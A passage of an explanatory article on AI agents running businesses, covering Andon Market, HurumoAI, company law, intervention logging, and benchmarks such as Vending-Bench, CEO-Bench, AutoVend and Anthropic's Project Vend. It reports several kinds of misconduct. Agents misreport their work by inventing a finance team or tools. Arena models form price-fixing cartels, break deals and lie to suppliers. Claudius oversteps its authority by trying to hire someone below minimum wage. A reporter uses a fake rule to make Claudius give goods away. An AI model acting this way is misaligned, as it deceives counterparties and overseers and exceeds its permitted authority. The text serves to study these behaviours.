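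Luna appears to make most of the daily decisions. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written under Luna's name on the shop's thirteenth day, lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, sales agreements with artists and changes to staff schedules. According to the post, no human approved any of these beforehand. Luna asked the Board for help when a tool broke, when it lacked some ability, or when it was unsure about strategy.

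The Board consists of people at Andon Labs. In *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, a Sherwood News interview from the shop's first weeks, Luna described seeking the Board's approval for "major strategic decisions" such as changes to opening hours, large capital expenses and shifts in policy. One Board member, Leah Stamm, also approved some financial matters.

The Board also sometimes intervened in daily operations. Luna told Sherwood News that it had kept reordering bottled water until Stamm asked it to think about whether the shop needed any. Luna then cancelled the order and offered free tap water. Stamm also told Luna to stop deferring so many decisions about prices and stock. This was meant to make Luna more independent, but it was still an intervention, because a human had changed how the AI made decisions.

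Andon Labs has ultimate control. Luna introduced itself to Sherwood News as the shop's "AI owner", but later in the interview acknowledged that Andon Labs owns the shop outright. Andon Labs also runs the computer systems that Luna depends on. In August, Stan identified Luna's model as Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) named Claude Opus 4.8. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows that by December the tablet in the shop displayed the name Claude Fable 5.2. Whoever changed the model in effect replaced the manager and kept the name, a decision similar to a board's appointment of a new chief executive.

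Much of this comes from Luna, and AI agents can misreport who decided what. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a vending-machine agent that a customer asked about fair prices. The agent credited its prices to a nonexistent pricing and finance team, then invented names for the four members. Another agent falsely claimed to have a tool that filled an Amazon shopping cart and waited for a human to approve the order by pressing the final button. Luna's post was a reply to a reader who wanted logs that separated human decisions from the AI's, but it gave only examples, which are much weaker evidence.

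### The dismissal of August 2026

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired an employee, the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human. The published accounts give this sequence:

1. Luna wrote an employee handbook. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal (The Star's account).
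2. Luna lost track of the handbook. The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Over several months Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training but took no contractual action, according to Stan.
3. Andon Labs told Luna to carry out "a deep memory search" for its rules, then to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit", as The Star reports.
4. Luna first recommended a formal warning, then dismissal, according to Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*.
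5. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised that the dismissal should happen in a conversation, which meant that a human had to do it, according to Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026).

Andon Labs acknowledged in its announcement that "we had to remind her to act", but shorter accounts often leave this out. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records only that the AI fired a worker. KQED's introduction attributes the decision to Luna without mentioning the reminder.

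Of the human acts in this sequence, the reminder mattered most. Luna had tolerated the lateness for months, so without the reminder the employee would probably have kept the job for longer. The reminder's wording also suggested an answer, because people rarely ask a manager "is this person really the right fit?" about someone who is doing well. The reviewers could have refused the decision but did not. Holding the conversation, like unpacking boxes, carried out a decision that someone else had made.

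Deciding which questions a manager has to consider is a form of power. If a company's directors told its human chief executive to reread the attendance rules and reconsider one employee, and the executive then dismissed that employee, most people would say the directors had taken part in the decision.

Andon Labs then replayed the situation with other AI models. According to The Star, it found that the most advanced models would have reached the same verdict, while weaker ones would have been more hesitant. This is evidence that strong models can judge a case once someone presents it to them. To find out whether they would have noticed the problem on their own, Andon Labs would have to replay the preceding weeks without the reminder. Petersson thought a human manager "would have fired this person much earlier".

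The human review was deliberate. Lichtenberg reports that Andon Labs formally employs the shop's workers, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. This is a sensible way to treat people who work in an experiment, but it means that humans share at least one important decision right, the right to dismiss workers, so the shop is not fully automated.

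### HurumoAI, a trading firm and fixed code

The journalist Evan Ratliff started HurumoAI in June 2025 with two AI agents as co-founders and three as employees. The agents were responsible for building and running the company day to day, as he explains in Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*. Their product was Sloth Surf, an app that watches online videos for people who want to stop procrastinating and sends them a summary. "The only human involved was me", Ratliff wrote in WIRED's *All of My Employees Are AI Agents, and So Are My Executives*, although the agents later hired and briefly supervised a human intern.

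*A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that Ratliff was chief executive of HurumoAI alongside an AI co-chief executive called Kyle. He said that managing the agents meant telling them what to do all day, and to try again when they got it wrong. That makes HurumoAI close to a one-person company, but not a pure example, because the agents also acted without his direction. When the agent serving as chief technology officer once phoned him, Ratliff realised that his staff had been talking without him and "deciding to do things I hadn't directed them to do".

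The agents also chose the name Sloth Surf. Ratliff was not very fond of it and could have overruled them, but he let it stand. The name was therefore the agents' decision, even though he controlled the company as a whole.

Software at an automated trading firm might buy and sell shares thousands of times a second. No human could approve each order, so the software makes all the daily decisions. Humans choose the markets, set the risk limits, decide how much money the software may use, and can switch it off. The software therefore makes almost all of the firm's decisions, but none of those in the upper two layers.

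The other extreme is an organisation that runs on fixed code. A smart contract is a program that carries out its terms automatically. It is stored on a blockchain, a database that many computers maintain together. A group could put money into a smart contract that lends to anyone who deposits enough collateral, charges 5% interest and sells the collateral of anyone who fails to repay. If the group then does nothing more, the organisation can keep lending for years with no human making its decisions.

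A lending program that runs without human decisions would not be a fully automated company, because no AI makes the decisions either. Programmers set the interest rate and the lending rules in advance. If the collateral turned out to be counterfeit, the program would keep accepting it unless the programmers had foreseen the problem. A company test therefore has to establish both that humans did not make the decisions and that an AI did.

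| Case | Daily operations | Strategy | Ultimate control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andon Market | Mostly Luna, with occasional human corrections | Luna and the Board | Andon Labs |
| HurumoAI | Mostly AI agents | AI agents and Ratliff | Ratliff |
| Automated trading firm | Software | Humans | Humans |
| Organisation run by fixed code | Code | The code's authors, in advance | Anyone who can change the code; otherwise nobody |
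| Fully automated company | AI | AI | AI, or AI with a human owner who never acts |

### What company law requires

Company law is mostly about who holds a power, and much less about who uses it. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under section 141 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board manages a corporation or directs its management, and every director must be a "natural person", meaning a human being. California and Nevada also require human directors, and Nevada's must be at least 18, according to *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC*.

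The requirement is easy to meet on paper. A Delaware board can have a single member. It can act without a meeting if every director consents in writing or electronically, and a director can arrange for a consent to take effect up to 60 days later. Suppose an AI runs a Delaware company and drafts each resolution for its only director, a retired accountant. If the accountant signs the resolutions without reading them, the AI makes the company's decisions even though its legal director is human.

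The accountant would be taking a risk. Section 141 protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, or on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. It does not mention AI systems, and a director who never reads the reports may have trouble claiming to have relied on them. Directors therefore have a legal reason to pay attention, but an outsider can't tell from a signature whether they did.

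The United Kingdom's rule is looser. Section 155 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires at least one director to be a natural person, but the others can be companies or firms. Before that Act, the UK had no restrictions on appointing a company as a director, according to the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2017). In 2015, Parliament passed a stricter rule that would generally require every director to be human, but section 155 remains on the statute book. An AI is not a human, a company or a firm, so it cannot be a director under either rule.

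Some lawyers would like to relax such rules. Daeenabi argues in a law journal that American corporations should be allowed to appoint AI directors alongside humans and organisations. If a state adopted this proposal, an AI could legally hold a power that it can now exercise only through a human. This would change the legal formalities of a company test more than the evidence it provides, since the retired accountant's company would make the same decisions either way.

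Limited liability companies (LLCs) are more flexible than corporations. Their owners, called members, can set most of the company's rules in a contract called an operating agreement. In 2021 Wyoming passed a law for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which use smart contracts to manage some or all of their affairs. The Wyoming Legislature's *Decentralized autonomous organizations* (2021) allowed an LLC to be "algorithmically run or managed (in whole or in part)". According to LexBlog, the smart contract prevailed if it conflicted with the company's founding document.

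The lawmakers found it hard to say who would own such a company. A working draft from the Wyoming Legislature (2020) defined a membership interest as a share in a member-managed DAO. A note in the draft suggested considering whether an entity could have a membership interest in an algorithm-managed DAO.

The law also kept a way for someone to intervene. Under the Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 73* (2021), an algorithmically managed DAO could form only if its smart contracts could be updated. The wording in force in 2026 goes further by giving management to the members, or to the members together with any smart contracts, according to Counsel Stack's *Wyoming § 17-31-109*. Code can still lawfully do the daily work while the members do nothing, but the members now share the legal power to manage.

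Neither version of the law requires the code to be intelligent. A program that pays out 1% of its funds on the first day of each month could help manage a Wyoming company. Legal recognition that software runs a company therefore provides almost no evidence of AGI.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in the mid-2010s that existing law might let software control an LLC with no humans in charge. A founder would set up an LLC with an operating agreement that commits it to follow a program's decisions. The founder would then withdraw, leaving the LLC with no members. In many states an LLC dissolves after 90 days without a member, but Bayern argued that a suitable operating agreement could prevent this. If he is right, the program could in effect own property and make contracts through the LLC, even though the law does not recognise the program as a person.

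Critics such as Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, reject this reading. They argue that LLC statutes assume a company has members, and that a court would be unlikely to let a founder use a drafting gap to create something no legislature intended. The dispute is partly about technical wording, which differs from state to state, and partly about how judges treat a literal reading with a surprising result.

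Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, warned in 2018 that companies controlled by algorithms could be useful for crime and terrorism, because there might be no human controller to punish. He also doubted that individual states would stop them, since states compete for company registrations and a strict state could lose business to a lenient one. His concern applies to crude programs as well as to AGI, because a company does not need to be intelligent to move stolen money.

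### Logging interventions

One way to judge whether human decisions produced a company's results is to log every intervention and ask whether the results would have differed without it. This is more workable than relying on job titles or legal documents, which don't show whether human decisions produced the results. An intervention is any human act that changes, approves, blocks or repairs what the AI decided. Reminders count, because they change an earlier decision to leave something alone.

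For each intervention, the log should record what the AI had decided or proposed, what the human did and what happened next. Testers can then estimate the result without human help:

result without interventions = actual result − gains from interventions + losses from interventions

Human intervention can make an AI look worse as well as better. Suppose an AI has to make a profit of $10,000 in a year, and its shop makes $14,000. The log records that a human cancelled an umbrella order that would have lost $7,000. Without that intervention, the shop would have made an estimated $7,000, and the AI would have failed. But if the human also rejected a plan to sell hot drinks that would have earned $5,000, the estimate rises to $12,000 and the AI passes.

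Andon Labs' early vending machines show how much one intervention can matter. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a "Happy Hour" and offered everything for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. By its own count, it had promised goods that would cost about $493,345 and had taken in $40. Total sales across all seven of the company's machines were a little over $14,000 at the time, according to Andon Labs. The agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and then cancelled the orders.

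The example also shows that the estimate can be hard to make, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the guidance. The customers were probably joking, and few would have gone to court over a one-dollar truck, so the agent's mistake might have cost much less than $493,345.

Testers can reduce this uncertainty by randomising which decisions a human reviews. If a human normally reviews all large orders, a computer could choose half of them at random to skip review. Comparing the two groups would show how much the reviews contribute, if there are enough orders and the AI does not know which ones a human will see. Petersson has suggested that companies build a "shadow copy" of themselves, run by an AI in parallel with the real business. It can show where the AI and the humans disagree, but not how real customers would respond to the AI's choices.

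If a human has approved all 400 of an AI's requests, the approvals have not changed any of those decisions, but requiring approval may still matter in future. If the human had a 0.75% chance of refusing each request, independently of the others, a run of 400 approvals would happen about 5% of the time. So the record is compatible with roughly three refusals in the next 400 requests, and one of those could prevent a disaster. The AI may also have chosen its requests carefully because it expected a review.

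Testers also need to decide whose actions to log. Customers who haggle over a price are part of the market, and human managers have to deal with them too. But Andon Labs found that its agents did better when someone reminded them to make a profit, and some of these reminders came from well-meaning customers. A customer who wants the experiment to succeed is acting more as an adviser than a buyer. The log should include such advice, along with any changes to the AI's instructions. A developer who adds "never offer discounts above 10%" is making a pricing decision for the company, even without a position there.

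Under this criterion, the retired accountant's signatures would not count against the AI, provided the accountant would have signed anything. The organisation that runs on fixed code would have no interventions in its log, so testers would also have to check whether a simple program could have done as well as the AI. At Andon Market, the log would need to include Stamm's question about bottled water, the reminder about the handbook and the change of model, along with every order that no human saw.

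## Simulated companies run by AI

Nobody has to log human interventions in a simulated business, because people can stay out of it. Researchers write software that simulates the customers and suppliers, choose a goal, a starting sum of money and an end date, and leave every business decision to an AI agent.

Simulation also lets many models start with the same cash in the same market and play several times each. Andon Market has run only once, which isn't enough to tell how much of its result was luck or how another model would have managed the same shop. Nobody loses real money when a simulated company fails, whereas a shop that Anthropic set up in its own office with Andon Labs lost money in its first phase.

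### Vending-Bench

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs published the first Vending-Bench in February 2025 to test whether an agent could keep a simple vending machine business going over a long period. The best-performing model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, turned $500 into an average net worth of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But runs could collapse, and in one case a Claude agent tried to report the machine's $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

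A harder version followed in November 2025. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes a run as follows:

1. The agent receives $500, an email address, a storage room and one vending machine in San Francisco. Its instructions say that only its bank balance after one year counts, so unsold stock is worth nothing at the end.
2. It searches the internet for wholesalers and orders goods by email.
3. The goods arrive at the storage room, and the agent uses tools to move them into the machine.
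4. Simulated customers buy more or less depending on the price, weather, season and day of the week. Card payments arrive automatically, but the agent has to collect the cash.
5. The location charges $2 a day. If the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early.

The daily fee adds up to $730 over the year, so an agent that does nothing would run out of money after 250 days.

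Suppliers cause much of the difficulty. Some quote unreasonable prices or make an attractive offer and then switch to a worse one, and even honest suppliers try to get as much as they can. Deliveries can be late, a reliable supplier can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand costly refunds. The harness provides notes and reminders because a simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and the agent has to remember agreements it made months earlier.

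Andon Labs usually averages five runs per model. The table tracks the top score in the single-player version and compares each average with the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong strategy could earn.

| Model | Reported | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | $5,478 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $11,182 | 18% |
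| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | $16,484 | 26% |

The best average tripled in a year. The most recent increase is less certain than the earlier ones, because Gemini 4 Carbon leads GPT-6 Astra by about $970 and the leaderboard lists a margin of error of ±$1,074 for Astra's score.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, concludes from the $63,000 estimate that even top models reach only a small fraction of skilled human performance. But the figure is Andon Labs' estimate of what a good strategy would earn, not the score of a human player. Because Andon Labs built the simulator, its estimate may rely on knowledge that no new player has. The estimate shows that much more money is available than the models earn, but not that an experienced shopkeeper would earn it.

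A newer model does not always earn more than the one it replaces. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which averages six runs per model, Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, about $1,900 less than Opus 5. A model that costs more to run does not always earn much more either. GPT-6 Sol made $14,428 and cost $104 in fees for a simulated year, while GPT-6 Astra made about $1,100 more and cost $810.

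More reasoning can even hurt an agent's performance. When an agent's history grows too long, the harness compacts it, replacing old messages with a summary that may omit something important. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens at its Max effort setting as at its High setting. This more than doubled the number of compactions, so the agent had more chances to lose important information.

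### An agent that had read about the test

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, finished twelfth, with $9,628. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that the model recognised the benchmark and recalled the paper about it, including that every product has a set price sensitivity, reference price and base level of sales.

This knowledge does not seem to have helped the agent. It treated a supplier's closure as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions, and it suspected that the firms it dealt with were fake. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and because it bargained poorly, it paid about 40% more for the same goods. It also had trouble remembering things. Andon Labs attributed the low score only partly to the agent's caution.

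Some of the suspicion was reasonable, since the benchmark's public description warns of dishonest suppliers and sudden closures. But an agent that spends the year looking for traps may be better at running a real machine than its low score suggests. Conversely, an agent that remembers the rules and uses them well could score far above its ability in an unfamiliar business, and no one could tell this from the final balance.

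### Competition, price-fixing and false claims

In the multiplayer version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run their own vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade and cooperate, but each receives its own score.

An Arena score depends on the other players, so it should not be ranked with single-player scores. In four Arena games in September 2026, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Claude Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. All three had earned more when playing alone, and Grok had earned more than Opus 5.5. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives $11,182 as Claude Opus 5's average in an Arena contest, but that figure is the model's single-player average on Andon Labs' leaderboard.

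That contest, in July 2026, set Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, all of which bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. The cut reduced its margin on each bottle from 65 cents to 64 and gave it the lowest price of the three.

Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site relaying the same coverage. After abandoning one deal with Kimi K3, Opus 5 did not mention it for a week, while both of Kimi's competitors undercut its prices. Opus 5 also started a wholesale business without being asked and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail pricing.

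Earlier Claude models behaved similarly. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel, and Andon Labs also found that the model lied about paying refunds. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often, and avoided the other kinds of misconduct. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Fable 5 had returned to the old pattern. It was the only one of three competitors to propose collusion, and it planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the rival's prices.

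By September the models had stopped colluding but still made false claims. Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all deceived suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure when it wrote the message, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up deliberately.

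In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier had refused to sell for $1.00. It falsely told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a previous distributor's price list. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. In its own notes, Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

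Dishonesty was not necessary for a high score. GPT-6 Astra never lied, according to Andon Labs, and earned more than any of the three models that did. But the score counts only the bank balance, so money made through a cartel counts as much as money made honestly. Suleyman's 2026 test requires the AI to make its money legally, so someone would have to read the agent's emails as well as its bank statement.

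This conduct may not predict how AI models would behave in real businesses. Five days before Andon Labs published its results for Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. The tests differ, so both findings can be correct. An agent that thinks it is playing a game might also act in ways it would avoid with real suppliers, as people do in poker. According to TechFeed's summary, Petersson responds that nobody has established that AI models separate simulations from reality as reliably as people do.

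### CEO-Bench

Running a vending machine involves a narrow range of decisions, and their results are soon clear. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) sets a broader task, in which an agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions, for 500 simulated days. The company starts with no customers and $1 million, and goes bankrupt if its cash falls below zero. The agent's score is the company's cash on the last day.

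The agent has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertisements, improving the product, adding computing capacity and negotiating with large customers. It writes Python programs to combine these tools and to search a company database of 19 tables. At the start of each simulated week, the harness deletes everything except the instructions and a memory file that the agent edits itself, so the agent loses any reasoning it has not recorded, such as why it raised a price.

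The hardest information for the agent to get is what customers want. The simulator creates customers from 26 groups that differ in budget and standards. Every customer has a maximum price and a minimum acceptable quality, and the minimum rises with the price. Suppose a customer requires a quality of 50 at $12 a month and 70 at $25. If the product's quality is 60, the customer subscribes at $12 and refuses at $25. The agent never sees these thresholds, only the resulting subscriptions, cancellations, complaints and social media posts.

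The thresholds also rise, because customers become more demanding when competitors release better products. Competitors copy broad improvements faster than improvements aimed at one group of customers. Costs tend to come before benefits. The company pays for a research project immediately, but how long the project will take and how much it will improve the product are uncertain. In its best run, Claude Fable 5 had spent more than a third of its starting cash by day 30.

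Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times, at its highest reasoning setting. The table lists the five best models and the rule-based program the researchers used for comparison.

| Player | Cash at the end of best run | Runs that went bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | $15,756,408 | Not applicable |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12,630,078 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11,313,982 | 2 of 3 |
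| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,399,209 | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,346 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,126 | 0 of 3 |

Only three models finished any run with more than the $1 million they started with, and four went bankrupt in every run. Ranking models by their best run overstates how well the inconsistent ones perform. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11 million in its best run, but its other two companies failed around day 190.

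The stronger models did some sophisticated work. Fable 5, for example, modelled when payments would arrive and how much cash would remain at several cancellation rates. It spent 88% of its product development money on improvements for particular customer groups, compared with 11% for Grok 4.20, which lasted no more than 59 days. Claude Opus 4.7 failed more cautiously, cutting spending early, then waiting and protecting its remaining cash.

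A high final balance did not always mean a healthy company. Opus 4.8 built a large customer base but had no customers left by the middle of its best run. GPT-5.6 Sol had wound its customer base down to zero by day 420. Of the three models that made money, only Fable 5 still had a working business in the last week. The other two were closer to Huang's app, which makes a fortune and then shuts down. A test of whether an AI can *run* a company would need to score the number of paying customers at the end, or hide the end date.

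The harness also affected results here. Chen and colleagues replaced their own simple harness with two programming products, Claude Code for Fable 5 and Codex for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models took fewer actions per simulated day and earned less. The researchers could not see all the details of either product, but they suspect that built-in instructions meant for software engineering were poorly suited to the task.

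### How a fixed program beat every model

The program that finished ahead of all 16 models uses no AI at all. It follows a few rules:

- Charge $12, $25 and $55 a month for three plans, and never change the prices.
- Serve one customer group. Spend $6,000 a day on improving the product for that group and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising to it.
- Spend $200 a day on general improvements.
- Spend five cents a day per subscriber on operations, or $100 a day if that is more.
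- Once a week, move computing capacity up or down by at most one step, aiming for 80% use.
- Stop all spending on improvements and advertising if cash falls to $100,000.

The program does no market research, ignores social media and never negotiates. It also spends boldly. Its fixed spending of almost $7,000 a day would bring it down to its cash floor in a little over four months if no customers came.

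The rule-based program had two advantages over the models. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of the rules over the full 500 days, using the same random seed as the models' runs, and reported the best one. A random seed fixes the chance events in a simulation, so the best version had been selected for this particular market. The program also placed its advertisements using the simulator's own table of which channel works best for each group, which the models had to work out from their sales records.

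The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the models are less capable than a simple program. A fairer contest would let each model practise 24 times, or would run the program in new markets without the table.

Once somebody knows which customers to serve and what to charge them, carrying out the plan takes no general intelligence. If a company test set its pass mark at $15 million in CEO-Bench, a program that simply follows such a plan would pass, even though it could not run a vending machine or hold a conversation. Passing would therefore not be sufficient evidence of AGI. Discovering a good plan in an unfamiliar market might require broad ability, but the final cash balance does not show whether a player discovered the plan or already had it.

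Chen and colleagues roughly estimate that a company could finish with up to $2.2 billion, more than 100 times what the program made. They assumed that all 26 customer groups stay with the company, then cut the total by about half to allow for practical difficulties. The figure is not based on a strategy that anyone has carried out. Approaching it would require winning over many kinds of customer, and the program's fixed rules include no attempt to do so.

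### AutoVend and a fairer baseline

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) compared newer models with a program that had no inside information. One agent manages 20 vending machines in factories, offices, homes and other sites for 180 simulated days. It starts with 40,000 yuan and chooses from 1,372 products. Orders reach a shared warehouse after about three days, and each visit to restock a machine costs 35 yuan. The score is cash plus all unexpired stock, valued at cost.

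The program uses standard stock-control methods. It estimates demand from the last 30 days of sales, sets a stock target that balances lost sales against waste, refills the machines weekly and tests small price changes. It uses only information that is also available to the AI agents. Its results barely changed across three random seeds, so they are unlikely to be due to a lucky market.

| Player | Average final assets (yuan) |
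|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 |
| Rule-based program | 210,970 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 |
| Kimi K3 | 91,520 |

GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program in all three of its runs and finished with 47% more on average. None of the other models' 12 runs beat the program, although every run made a profit. Simple programs therefore no longer outperform all AI agents at running simulated businesses. Several of the losing models were smaller or cheaper, so their scores do not represent the best their developers could offer.

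The weaker agents often repeated mistakes they had already corrected. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse had only three units left. It received an error and sent the three units to one machine. Five days later, it made the same four impossible requests and corrected them the same way. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash once paid for a second visit to a machine within two days to add four items, though the machine had earned only about 5 yuan since the first visit.

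Assets also grew more slowly between days 136 and 165 than between days 16 and 45 in 13 of the 15 runs. Shi and colleagues caution that seasons and stock levels had changed too, so this does not prove that the agents failed to learn. But there is no sign here that the agents steadily improved with experience, as a person new to the trade might.

AGI is usually defined by comparison with people, but neither AutoVend nor CEO-Bench includes a human player. In *Mini Amusement Parks*, a 2025 benchmark in which players build and run a theme park, humans outperformed the AI agents by a factor of 6.5 on the easy setting and 9.8 on the medium one. Those agents used models from 2025, and the best Vending-Bench 2 score has tripled since then, which suggests that the gap may now be much smaller.

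### What the simulators leave out

Every simulator limits a company to the actions that its designers programmed. CEO-Bench represents a product as a quality score. An agent can pay to raise the score but cannot invent a different product, because Chen and colleagues found no reliable way to judge new product ideas. They also left out legal compliance, security and raising money from investors. A real founder might spend most of the first year on these tasks.

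Even a simulator built on real data covers only part of a business. AutoVend's demand model uses six months of sales from 99 real vending machines. In a test against later sales, the model's total was within 0.7% of the actual volume. Its weekly figures for individual machines were off by a sales-weighted average of 47%, which was still better than assuming each machine would repeat its recent average. The researchers did not check the model's assumptions about how customers respond to prices, so a price that an agent finds profitable in AutoVend may not be profitable with real customers.

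Suppliers are especially difficult to simulate because they negotiate in words. Vending-Bench uses a language model to play them. Chen and colleagues object that such a supplier can reward promises the agent could never keep. An agent might offer to buy 50,000 cans next year in return for a discount today, and a language model might accept. A real wholesaler would be more likely to ask for a contract or a deposit, and would remember the broken promise. The supplier that matched Opus 5.5's invented soda price may be an example of this, though real suppliers also sometimes match a quote without checking it.

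CEO-Bench avoids the problem by deciding almost everything with explicit formulas. Its large customers negotiate, but each has a maximum price that persuasion cannot change. However, the formulas cover only what their designers anticipated, and a player who knows them can win with a fixed list of rules. A good argument can persuade real customers and suppliers, but they can also check whether it is true. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* takes the more expensive approach of having AI agents compete for profit with businesses in the real world.

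## Real businesses run by AI

A real business is a harder and more convincing test than a simulated one because real customers might haggle, lie or never turn up. But it also involves more human help. People stocked the shelves of the AI-run shops that opened in 2025 and 2026, and sometimes had to get the AI out of deals it should not have made.

### Anthropic's office shop

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, under the name Claudius. The shop was a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Claudius's instructions, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* reproduces in part, told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

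Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and talked to customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. It also kept notes on its balance and expected cash, because the shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once.

People from Andon Labs restocked the shop for an hourly fee. They also posed as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose email tool could not send real emails. The supply side was therefore partly staged, although the goods and customers were real. The customers were Anthropic employees, many of whom tried to make Claudius misbehave.

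The shop lost money. Its steepest loss came from a batch of metal cubes, after an employee jokingly asked for one made of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others made similar requests. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost, then sold them for less than it had paid. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run an office vending business, but thought better tools and instructions could fix many of the failures.

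Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the original model. The AI agent, Claudius, received a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. It could also send payment links, so customers could pay before it ordered anything. The business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to Anthropic's offices in New York and London. As the phase went on, weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

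Claudius also got a manager, an AI "CEO" called Seymour Cash. Cash set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. In one message it reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000 and put the remaining gap at $12,287.25, which was about $64 too low.

Discounts fell by about 80% after Cash arrived, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. These cost the business more than discounts because the business gave up all the revenue from those sales. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic thought the business might have started making money despite having Cash as its CEO. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the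 same blind spots, so it was a poor check on Claudius's judgement.

A checklist seems to have helped more. Anthropic told Claudius to research the price and delivery time of each new product before answering a request. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better models, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions during the same months, and its employees grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals. Humans also kept some important powers. Only they could pay suppliers, so that Claudius would always check with a person before buying.

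People also stepped in at other times. An engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign. Cash cancelled the plan only after another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law, bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, until a colleague told it that it had no authority to employ anyone. A log of interventions would have to include both corrections, since the onion contract could have been costly if nobody had objected.

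### The Wall Street Journal's machine

Anthropic wanted testers who were still interested in tricking Claudius, so it offered a machine to The Wall Street Journal's newsroom in November 2025. Reporters tried both the original setup and the newer one with a CEO.

Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule about disclosing someone's identity and had to "stop charging for goods". The rule was obviously fake, but Claudius cut every price to zero, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025). It also ordered a live fish and, within days, had given away nearly all its stock. The free goods included a PlayStation 5 that staff had persuaded it to buy for marketing, according to the extract in NextDraft's *Bottom of the News*.

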